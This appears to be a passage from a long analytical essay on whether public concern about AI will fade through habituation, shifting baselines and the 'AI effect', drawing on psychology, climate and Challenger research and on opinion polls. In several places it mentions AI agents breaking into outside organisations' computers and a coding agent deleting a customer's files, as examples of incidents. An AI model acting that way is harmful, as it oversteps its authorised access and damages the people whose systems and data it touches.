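Because the theory involves two hidden processes with opposite effects, it can fit almost any trend after the fact. Davis and Egger warn that a single measure of behaviour can't distinguish the two, and a poll is a single measure. Some habituation could therefore have occurred even while American concern rose in 2025 and 2026.

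### Other reasons for a weaker reaction

Suppose a woman who used to read every story about AI break-ins now scrolls past them. If she has habituated, she still believes the stories and thinks break-ins are dangerous, but she feels less when she reads about one. Her scrolling has at least three other possible explanations.

She may be tired of news in general, in which case she will also skip stories about wars and elections. She may have concluded from the outcomes so far that break-ins rarely hurt anyone. A pause in the news wouldn't reverse that change of belief, though evidence of serious harm could. Or she may have stopped trusting the people who issue the warnings, as can happen after false alarms. A source she does trust could then worry her again straight away.

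Habituation is hard to separate in practice from learning that something is harmless. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe habituation as a way of learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, and review evidence that it can be tied to the setting where it developed. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, also explain long-term habituation as learning, in which an animal comes to associate a place with a stimulus and is no longer surprised by it there. They note that researchers agree on the features of habituation but not on the theory behind them.

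### Frightening news about COVID-19

The pandemic was close to a natural test of habituation, because frightening news kept coming while the death toll rose. Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, collected 1,465 American tweets from January to early December 2020 that linked to news articles about the virus. They used software to measure the percentage of words in each article and tweet that expressed anxiety, such as "worried" or "threatens". They then divided the tweets into four bands by how many Americans had died of the virus by the day each was posted.

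In the lowest band, each extra percentage point of anxiety words in an article multiplied the odds that the tweet contained anxiety words by 2.65. For articles with no anxiety words, the odds of an anxious tweet were 59% lower once deaths had passed about 134,000 than at the start. The researchers concluded that people had become desensitised and were much less frightened by the news.

Their results don't really show that frightening articles lost their power. If they had, the link between anxious articles and anxious tweets should have weakened as deaths rose, but none of the changes in that link was statistically significant. For whether a tweet contained any anxiety words, the estimate for the highest band was stronger than at the start, at about 5 (2.65 × 1.90). For how anxious the anxious tweets were, the link seemed to weaken, but this too could be chance. The clearer finding is that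 fewer tweets were anxious in the later months, whatever the article's content.

Habituation is one explanation for that. But the study used the total number of deaths so far, which can only go up, so anything else that changed during 2020 would fit the data about as well. For example, people learned more about who was most at risk and settled into new routines. The tweets also came from a fresh sample each week, so people who were anxious in March may have stopped posting about the virus by October. The researchers also had to change their method of collecting tweets in August. Analysing these tweets alone can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of time, new information and a changing group of users.

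*Exposure to the COVID-19 news on social media and consequent psychological distress*, a telephone survey of 1,563 Iranian adults in 2020, seems to support the opposite view. Exposure was associated with about twice the odds of anxiety (odds ratio 2.21) and of having changed health behaviour. This can't settle the question either, since anxious people may look for more news.

### An experiment with repeated headlines

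To avoid these problems, researchers have to decide who sees which stories. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, sent 607 Americans five news headlines a day by text message for 15 days. All the headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, each person rated eight headlines they had seen before and eight new ones. Different people had different headlines repeated, so the repeated stories were not simply milder ones.

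On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the repeated wrongdoings 1.43 points less unethical than the new ones. They also felt less angry about the repeated ones, and this drop in anger statistically accounted for most of the difference in ratings. Distrust of the source can't explain the milder judgements, because people were more likely to believe the repeated headlines, all of which were false.

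The effect is real but small. The average rating of a repeated wrongdoing was still 79 out of 100, and the effect was about half as large as in earlier laboratory experiments. Early repetitions lowered the rating more than later ones. By the researchers' estimate, each doubling in the number of viewings lowered it by about half a point (0.80 × ln 2 ≈ 0.55). If that held far beyond the 16 viewings they tested, a thousand viewings would lower the rating by only 5 or 6 points.

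Repetition can also make an event seem more serious, because people may infer that the event is notorious and that many others are outraged. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) found that this inference can offset the numbing. In most of the paper's experiments, repetition still made people more lenient. In one from the online supplement, 1,003 British participants who saw the same wrongdoing reported by several outlets judged it 1.87 points less unethical. But when the researchers told people that each repeated story had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition no longer made them more lenient, though it still dulled their feelings.

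This is probably the closest parallel in news to the two-process theory, and it is relevant to AI because a major incident usually comes with a lot of public outrage. It also means a poll could miss habituation altogether. People's feelings about AI incidents might be fading while their stated opinion stays the same, because they can see that everyone else is still upset.

None of these experiments measured fear, though, and anger at a company that harms animals may not fade in the same way as fear for one's own safety.

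### A talk about extinction at Harvard

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

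In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the increase concentrated among people who had heard little about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
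|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people with the most exposure reacted least. This could be habituation, but a simpler explanation is that they had already heard the arguments. Someone who has read the book has little reason to change their estimate when the author repeats its arguments on stage.

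That explanation also has a weakness, because if the arguments had already persuaded the familiar group, their estimates should have been higher than the newcomers' before the talk. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's starting estimates, which also rules out the idea that the familiar group had no room left to move up. The most likely reason is who attended. A newcomer who goes to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably already worried, while people who know the subject may come for professional reasons or to disagree. Familiar people may also have firmer views, which one more talk is less likely to shift.

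Researchers could test habituation against the simpler explanation by inviting the familiar group back after a year without AI arguments. If the group had habituated, the same talk should affect them more the second time, because habituated responses recover after a pause. If they simply knew the arguments, the talk should still have very little effect. Researchers could also measure feelings separately from risk estimates, since a person can put the risk at 50% and feel nothing about it.

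The samples were also small. Nine newcomers (60%) raised their estimates, and two experts lowered theirs. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study is good evidence that one evening can make newcomers more worried, at least for an hour, but little evidence that repeated exposure makes anyone numb.

### From one person's reaction to a nation's opinion

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that repetition lowers the public's alarm. The experiments support a modest version of this for individuals. People who keep seeing similar bad news tend to feel a little less about it each time, unless something else makes it seem more serious.

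A population's average reaction can rise while individuals habituate, because news reaches different people at different times. In the invented example, the mild stimulus produces a reaction of 10 the first time and 4 the fourth time. Suppose one in ten people see the first story about an AI break-in, so the average reaction across the population is 1. By the fourth story, half the population is paying attention. The original tenth now react at 4, but another four-tenths are seeing such a story for the first time and react at 10, so the average is 4.4 (0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 10). It has more than quadrupled even though everyone who saw all the stories has habituated. The average can also fall without any habituation, for example if people turn to other news.

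The reflex research gives less support to premise 3, that lowered alarm carries over to graver events. Habituation spreads most to similar stimuli, and responses to strong stimuli habituate less. So years of chatbots inventing court cases and giving wrong answers should do little to dull people's reaction to an AI system that shuts down a hospital.

Gradual escalation is the exception. In a 1969 experiment that Davis and Egger cite, Davis and Allan Wagner exposed some rats to tones that grew steadily louder. These rats later startled less at a very loud tone than rats that had heard that tone from the start. Under the two-process theory, each increase was probably too small to cause much sensitisation, so habituation could build up almost unopposed. If AI incidents get worse in small steps, the pessimist's prediction becomes much more plausible.

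But a rat's startle lasts a fraction of a second and involves no judgement about whether the tone matters. People can recognise that a hospital shutdown is worse than a wrong answer even if their pulse hardly changes, and they can demand safeguards because of that. To test premise 3, researchers would need to show randomly chosen people a gradually worsening series of AI incidents over several weeks, then compare their response to a grave incident with that of people who had seen none of the earlier ones. They would need to record what people felt, how dangerous they thought the incident was and what they wanted done about it, because habituation might weaken the feelings without changing the other two responses.

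## Shifting baselines: how the abnormal becomes normal

People can miss a growing danger even if their reactions have not weakened. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly explained how in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries researchers treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, so it starts from a lower baseline. Each generation therefore notices only the modest decline during its own career and misses the total loss.

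If baselines shift this way for AI, people will still react strongly to anything they see as abnormal, but they will stop seeing chatbots inventing court cases, and later agents breaking into servers, as abnormal.

### Two ways to lose the old standard

In a 2009 review of the evidence, Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of the problem. In generational amnesia, older people remember the earlier state, but younger people never knew it and nobody tells them. In a fishing village, for example, grandparents may still remember how big the cod used to be. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now.

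Evidence for the generational form comes from British birds. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, compared what members of the public believed about bird numbers with the real trends, and found that the perceived baseline was moving with each generation. A few participants also showed personal amnesia, according to Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), a magazine article about the research. They knew roughly how common the birds were now but remembered no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely both to know about the decline and to support conservation. This bears on premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that precautions depend on public alarm, because people who don't know what they have lost may not ask anyone to protect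 what is left. (Older people may also just be fonder of sparrows.)

Other researchers have found little sign of the effect. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, people's experience made no significant difference to how abundant they thought six species were, had been at their peak, or should be. The differences were so small that the researchers expected them to matter little in practice, even if a larger sample made them statistically detectable. So baselines don't always shift between generations.

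### A doubling danger that looks steady

Suppose a man moves into a house beside a railway, and the traffic later grows from 20 trains a day to 60. If he habituates to the trains, he stops noticing them. If his baseline shifts, he still hears every train and dislikes it as much as he did on the first day, but he now thinks of 60 a day as normal and would complain only if there were 90. A sudden loud noise might make a habituated man notice the trains again, but a man whose baseline has shifted would need a record such as an old timetable to find out that there used to be 20 a day.

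In the invented figures below, serious AI incidents double every year, and people compare each year with the average of the previous two.

| Year | Incidents | Average of previous two years | Ratio to that average | Ratio to year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | | | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 160 | 60 | 2.7 | 16 |

Someone who remembers year 0 sees a sixteenfold increase by year 4. Someone with a two-year memory sees a year that is 2.7 times worse than usual, the same ratio as in years 2 and 3, and it would stay the same for as long as the doubling continued. A longer memory gives a higher ratio, but it still stays constant. If people compared each year with the average of those two, three and four years earlier, the ratio would always be about 6.9.

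A shifting baseline therefore doesn't necessarily reduce concern. Concern stays level when a danger grows at a constant rate and falls when growth slows. Pew's surveys of Americans have found roughly level concern since 2023. If year 5 brought 176 incidents, a rise of only 10%, the ratio would drop to about 1.5 (176 ÷ 120), and concern would fall even though there were more incidents than in any previous year.

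The example assumes that people have some idea of how many incidents there are and that they think in proportions. Both assumptions may be wrong. Few people count incidents, and if people notice the number of extra incidents rather than the proportion, the gap between the current year and the recent average grows from 25 to 50 to 100, and their alarm should keep growing too. A level trend in a poll also fits the simpler explanation that most people settled their view of AI in 2023.

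### How long people remember the weather

The best estimate of how quickly a baseline moves comes from tweets about the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to identify tweets about the weather, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to test this method. They then compared each county's temperature in each week with its average for the same week in 1981–1990.

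Some places had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, and the change also differed between seasons. The researchers could therefore compare counties that were having equally unusual weather by the old standard but had seen different amounts of such weather in recent years. If people judged the weather against a fixed idea of normal, their recent experience shouldn't have affected how much they tweeted about it.

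In cold conditions, a week 3°C colder than the 1980s average set off extra tweets about the weather at first, but after more than five years of such cold the extra tweets had disappeared. From this decline, Moore and colleagues estimated that people's idea of normal is a weighted average of the weather two to eight years ago, with the most weight on two to four years ago. Remarks about hot, humid weather faded even faster, though this estimate was less precise.

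To check whether people had simply adapted to the cold, for example by buying warmer clothes, they also used software to measure the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of continuous exposure. People had stopped remarking on the weather but still felt worse because of it. Brady and Effron found the opposite with repeated news of wrongdoing, where people's feelings faded while their stated judgement could stay the same.

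The researchers then applied their estimate to simulations of US temperatures up to 2100 under high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming is very large compared with 1981–2010, but barely above zero compared with a baseline that keeps moving. Against that moving baseline, 26% of years would seem cooler than expected.

Tweeting about the weather is a weak measure of concern, and Moore and colleagues warn that the link with support for climate policy is not straightforward. They studied only average temperatures, and suggest that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. Most AI incidents in the news are more like storms than a slightly warm week, because each is a separate event with a date, a victim and often a company to blame. The effect on mood may not carry over to AI either, because cold weather is unpleasant for everyone who goes outside, while a break-in at a software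 company does not affect most of the people who read about it.

Nobody knows whether the public's memory for AI covers the same period. If it does, people's idea of normal in December 2026 comes mostly from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots would seem normal by now, but agents that break into other organisations' computers would only begin to seem normal in 2028. A shifting baseline hides a change only if the baseline moves about as fast as the change, and AI has been changing much faster than the climate. With a lag of two years or more, each new kind of AI incident should still look abnormal when it arrives, unless people adjust to AI more quickly than they adjust to the weather.

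### What counts as an incident

People's standards can also shift within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. They did so even when the researchers told them that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when the researchers instructed and paid them to be consistent.

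The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, students were more likely to see neutral ones as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This may help explain why people who work on a social problem often can't tell that it is shrinking.

AI incidents are becoming more common, however, so the reverse case matters more here. Levari and colleagues tested it once, with 22 students. For about half of them, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and these students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. If people judge AI incidents the same way, frequent incidents will make them less likely to count borderline cases as incidents. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files might have been a scandal in 2023, but in a year of break-ins it may seem like an ordinary software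 fault.

This is weak evidence for a claim about public opinion. The experiments with faces and research proposals tested only what happens when examples become rarer, so the finding that matters for AI, about examples becoming more common, comes from a few students looking at coloured dots. The effect was also limited to borderline cases. Students who saw more and more blue dots changed their answers about colours in the middle of the range but still called the bluest dots blue. By analogy, people might stop counting minor failures as AI incidents but still recognise a grave one, which counts against premise 3, that lowered alarm carries over to graver events.

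One explanation for these shifts is that people judge each example against others they have seen. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes a theory in which this judgement depends on where the example falls between the mildest and the most extreme, and on how it ranks among the rest. On this theory, an AI incident with a severity of 5 looks serious when the worst so far is a 6, but moderate once there has been a 10. Worsening incidents would therefore make earlier ones look milder even if incidents didn't become more frequent. But Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal, since researchers have found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

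Whether people find out if they were right also matters. In many older experiments, people became more willing to report a target when targets were common, the opposite of what happened with the dots. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that work on this conflict by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suggests the direction can depend on whether participants get feedback after each answer. Levari and colleagues gave none in the dot experiment. A newspaper reader who dismisses a story about an AI failure rarely learns whether it was a real warning, so the dot experiment may be the better guide to how readers respond. A programmer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files finds out quickly. Frequent failures could therefore make heavy users more alert and people who only read about AI less alert.

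### Why the Challenger disaster is a different case

The best-known example of a danger becoming normal is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff.

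The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA managers had followed their procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find that they had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the shuttle's seals. After each flight they examined the damage, tried to fix the cause and judged the remaining risk acceptable. They compared the next flight's damage with what they had accepted last time, so the limit kept moving without anyone deciding to abandon the original one. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

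The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* describes three kinds of signal. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Some were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took the repeating pattern as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that pieces of insulating foam broke off during launch.

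Vaughan's explanation depends on features of NASA that the public doesn't share. NASA had to decide repeatedly whether to launch, with a schedule to meet and an annual budget to win from Congress. Senior officials relied on the project engineers' assessments, so each review confirmed the one below it. Members of the public don't approve launches or sign off on risk assessments. The theory applies much better to an AI company deciding whether a model that misbehaved in testing is safe enough to release.

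Still, the case contains two lessons about public alarm. First, NASA's relaxed attitude to one fault did not spread to very different ones. It continued to ground the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, while tolerating ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to survive. Second, a lowered standard can be fatal even if it doesn't spread. The disaster came from a worse instance of the same fault that NASA had learned to accept.

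Flying with damaged seals looked deviant to outsiders as soon as they heard about it after the accident. They still had the old standard because nobody had been updating them after every flight. This complicates the case for having AI companies disclose each small failure. Regular disclosure gives the public a chance to object in time, but it may also make failures seem normal, as regular flights made damaged seals seem normal to NASA's engineers.

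### Would a yes-or-no record help?

If people lose track of slow change, a better record might help them notice it. The idea for one such record came from Princeton, New Jersey, where an undergraduate, Grace Liu, noticed that the local lake had not frozen for several winters. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes how long-term residents missed the skating, although the town had seen few dramatic effects of climate change.

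In experiments published in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about a fictional town with cold winters. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph that showed only whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time.

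People who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen the temperatures. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

Part of the reason seems to be an illusion of sudden change. The underlying change was gradual in every graph, but 73% of people who saw a lake record thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a shift also rated the effect of climate change higher. A statistical model that looked for sudden shifts also wrongly detected them more often in the lake records. Year-to-year variation can hide a small rise in temperature, but a run of winters without ice looks like a sudden change.

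Liu and colleagues conclude that communicators should define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions instead of warning people about gradual change. They recommend showing both kinds of graph together to avoid misleading anyone. They don't know whether the effect lasts, because participants saw a whole history at once and rated it immediately. People living through the change might get used to a lake that never freezes.

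An equivalent record for AI might show whether, in each year, a developer disclosed that one of its agents had broken into an outside organisation's computers. For 2026 the answer is yes. But the answer may be yes every year from now on, and that would soon become normal. The lake record was informative because the lake froze in some years and not in others. Recording whether each month passed without such a break-in would preserve more of that variation, much like factory signs that count the days since the last accident.

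Whoever keeps the record would have to write down a definition of a break-in in advance and stick to it, or their idea of what counts could narrow as cases became more common. They would also depend on what companies disclose, so several months without a reported break-in might mean that systems were safer or that companies were disclosing less. The public can't inspect a developer's security tests the way anyone can see whether a lake has frozen.

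### Has the public's idea of normal moved?

Adults under 30 have the shortest memory of a world without AI, yet Pew found them growing more worried. This is a serious objection to the idea that concern depends mainly on what people are used to, but it doesn't test generational amnesia. The youngest adults in Pew's 2026 survey were about 14 when ChatGPT came out, so they can remember life without it. Children who were four at the time won't be old enough for a survey of adults until about 2036.

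Young adults may also be using a different baseline. Someone looking for a first job can compare today's vacancies with those an older sibling found five years earlier. People can judge the present against a past they didn't experience if somebody tells them what it was like.

*From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of students and staff at Ulster University in the UK, including young people who use AI constantly. The surveys ran each February from 2024 to 2026. The paper reports 1,665 participants in total, but its yearly figures add up to 2,023, perhaps because some people took part more than once. Each year's sample was mostly new, so the results can't show how individuals changed.

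Among students, using AI became routine. On a five-point scale of agreement, their average answer on whether they had experience with AI text generators rose by 0.39 points between 2024 and 2026. Over the same two years, their agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.26 points, and their agreement that people in education use it for good and helpful reasons fell by 0.20. Students and staff also continued to reject AI marking. In every year, nearly half of respondents strongly disagreed that they would trust it. (On whether students came to favour restricting AI in coursework, the paper contradicts itself. The results section reports an increase and the discussion a decrease.)

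So AI became a normal part of university life without becoming more welcome. If students had lowered their standards to accept the tools' faults, AI's perceived value should have stayed level or risen. But Gerard and colleagues asked only about AI's use and value in education, not its dangers. A student can be disappointed with a chatbot's essays and have no opinion about agents that break into servers.

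A shifting baseline could even have caused the disappointment. A student who was amazed in 2023 that a machine could write an essay may by 2026 expect a good one, and think less of AI when it falls short. In that case the students got used to AI's achievements rather than its failures.

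## The AI effect: redefining intelligence after each success

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A student who is no longer amazed that a machine can write an essay, for example, may then decide that writing one never took much intelligence. Unlike the shifting baseline in fisheries, this doesn't require anyone to forget the past. People remember that chess once seemed like proof of a great mind, but they no longer think it is.

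The effect matters to the pessimistic argument because someone who explains away every advance may never conclude that AI has become powerful enough to worry about.

### Who said it first

The best-known description of the AI effect comes from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI research, *Machines Who Think*, first published in 1979. As Daring Fireball (2016) quotes it, every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was chorus of critics to say, 'That's not thinking'".

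The computer scientist Larry Tesler had a shorter version, usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In *CV*, a list of his adages and coinages, Tesler says his actual words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". (He gave this date decades later.) The usual wording comes largely from Douglas Hofstadter, who printed it as Tesler's theorem in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds and machines.

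Hofstadter's version is about a field of research, while Tesler's is about how people see themselves. Most fields lose interest in problems once they have solved them. Tesler wrote that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

### Four tests that machines passed

Hofstadter also guessed in his book that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player, and that a program able to do so would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He argued that the win explained nothing about how people play. Others dismissed it as brute force because the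 machine searched through enormous numbers of moves.

In the early 2010s, the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed testing machines on Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. They thought a machine would need something like understanding to pass, provided that the questions couldn't be answered from word associations alone. By 2019 the best programs got about 90% right. Scott Alexander describes what followed in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten). Some scientists suspected that the answers had been in the training data. A few years later, he writes, everyone accepted that chatbots could handle pronouns, but nobody thought this had much to do with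 the nature of intellect.

**Conversation.** Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if people couldn't tell it from a human in a typed conversation. He expected that by about 2000, machines would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had questioners chat with a person and a machine at the same time. The questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a humanlike character. Alexander had predicted in 2024 that no one would care when a machine passed, and that people would decide the test had been wrong.

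**Mathematics.** After AI passed the pronoun test, people said other things would convince them. Alexander's essay lists some of these, including art, poetry and new mathematical proofs. At the time AI could find new proofs only in one narrow field, and hardly anyone was interested in them. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Olympiad problems come from several fields, so the complaint about narrowness no longer held, but they are set for school students and have known answers. Neither limitation applies to the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that made headlines in November 2026. It is too early to know what people will now say about mathematics and intelligence.

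### Why people keep revising the standard

Alexander offers three explanations and accepts all of them to some degree. They make different predictions, so evidence could in principle separate them.

One explanation is that the tasks were easier to fake than expected. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, convinced some users by turning their own statements back into questions. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, it still passed as the human 23% of the time. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* takes this view of the victories at chess, checkers and the quiz show Jeopardy, suggesting that the machines' methods seem nothing like human thought, so perhaps we should marvel at how much they do "without any genuine intelligence". The best evidence for this explanation is a machine, such as Deep Blue, that passes a test but fails at things any person who passed could do.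 The explanation is weaker when a single system can write poems, prove theorems and fix software, because the system would need a separate trick for each.

Tesler thought people were protecting human uniqueness. McCorduck later argued similarly that the definition of "thinking" is social, not scientific, and that the Western intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence had grown too old to press the question. If they were right, people should rate a piece of work lower when they learn that a machine made it, and value other human qualities more after hearing about AI's progress. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin supported the second prediction in *The AI Effect* (2023), finding that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This shows that people adjust their idea of humanity, but not that they do so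 out of wounded pride.

The remaining explanation is that any intelligence looks mechanical once someone understands it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, treated human genius this way in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. He suggested that a child who happens to get interested in how to learn better might improve exponentially, so first-rate creativity could be the result of "little childhood accidents". On this view, people should think less of any intelligent system, including the brain, once they learn how it works. Language models are hard to fit into this explanation, because many people dismiss them even though researchers still can't fully explain how they reach their answers. Perhaps a phrase like "it just predicts the next word" feels enough like an explanation.

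Alexander leans towards this last view and even suggests that intelligence may be a meaningless concept. That doesn't follow, because, as Rad Geek People's Daily's *What I’m Reading* objects, a complex concept with fuzzy edges can have parts that lack the features of the whole, just as a dog can bark although none of its cells can. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) makes a related point with the word "water", which works well in conversation even though there is no exact limit on how much mineral content water can have.

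### Honest revision or moving the goalposts

Replacing a test of intelligence is good scientific practice when a machine can pass it with a simple trick. But a critic who will never be satisfied can give the same reason for rejecting any test.

To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the critic stated the new criterion before the next result came in and whether they say what result would change their mind.

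The scientists who doubted the early pronoun scores do well on both. Levesque and colleagues had said from the start that word associations shouldn't be enough to answer the questions, so the complaint was not invented after the machines succeeded. In 2019 other researchers published WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new questions, and filtered it to remove giveaway associations. The best program scored 79% and people scored 94%. Anyone could see what a machine had to do next, and later models closed much of the gap. (The further step, deciding that pronouns had never mattered much, looks less innocent.)

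The brute-force objection to chess holds up less well. Hofstadter's forecast was about what a program could do, while this objection is about how the program did it, and those who raised it rarely said how much searching was too much. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, provided a test in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. If brute force had been the problem, chess should have recovered some of its standing as a sign of intelligence, but it didn't. A critic could reply that AlphaZero still examined tens of thousands of positions a second, far more than any person can. That may be a fair point, but it would be more convincing if critics had said in advance how many positions were too many.

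Some critics never set a test that a machine could pass. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, argues that a computer only does what we know how to order it to do, so each new feat demonstrates our progress and not the machine's. This position is consistent and hasn't changed, but because no achievement could count against it, it gives no warning when machines become more capable.

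A critic who fails the two questions can still be right. Deep Blue could only play chess, and people were right to stop treating chess as a measure of general intelligence, even if some of them gave a reason they didn't stick to.

### What the public thinks machines can do

All of this concerns scientists and essayists, and the public may think differently. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who say AI does worse than people has fallen slightly since 2023 for driving and medical advice, and by six points for financial advice. Nearly all of that movement went to "about as well" rather than "better". Helping students with homework is the only task for which the share rating AI above humans has grown, from 26% to 29%.

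These changes are small, but they don't measure the AI effect itself. The rows on driving and diagnosis compare AI with professionals, and a person can think that AI drives as well as a human and also that driving takes no intelligence. YouGov's polls come closer because some include direct questions about thinking.

| What YouGov asked Americans to compare | AI is better | AI is worse | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
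| Thinking and reasoning, compared with humans | 17% | 43% | May–June 2026 |
| Ability to think, compared with the average person | 33% | 29% | July 2026 |
| Questions that require factual knowledge | 44% | 18% | July 2026 |
| Questions that require complex reasoning | 33% | 28% | July 2026 |
| Questions that require creativity | 25% | 37% | July 2026 |
| Driving cars | 16% | 54% | August 2025 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 43% | August 2025 |

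The top row comes from YouGov (2026) and the July figures from YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*. Americans can hardly have raised their opinion of AI that much in seven weeks, so most of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from the wording. People asked about "humans" may picture humans at their best. Changing the standard from the average person to the best person is one of the easiest ways to move the goalposts without noticing. McCorduck replied that most people don't think like Einstein any more than machines yet do.

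In July, another 25% said AI and the average person were about equal, so 58% rated AI's thinking at least as highly as an ordinary human's. That is hard to square with a strong AI effect in the general public. It also bears on a less famous prediction of Turing's, which The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* discusses: that within fifty years the public would have no qualms about using the word "thinking" for what computers do. He seems to have been about 25 years early. (The poll did invite this, since its question took for granted that AI can think.)

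Americans are less willing to trust AI to create original ideas (38%) than to provide accurate information (47%), according to YouGov's poll from spring 2026. This gap could reflect the AI effect, with people reserving the idea of intelligence for whatever machines have not yet clearly mastered, or it could reflect an accurate judgement that machines are less creative. A single poll can't distinguish the two.

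The differences between groups are more informative. In July, people who used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans at all three kinds of question than were people who rarely or never used it. If contact with AI made it seem like a mere trick, heavy users should be the least impressed, although people who think highly of AI may also choose to use it more. In the May–June poll, 48% of adults under 45 said AI reasons as well as humans or better, compared with 31% of older adults, roughly as McCorduck's remark about an ageing generation would suggest.

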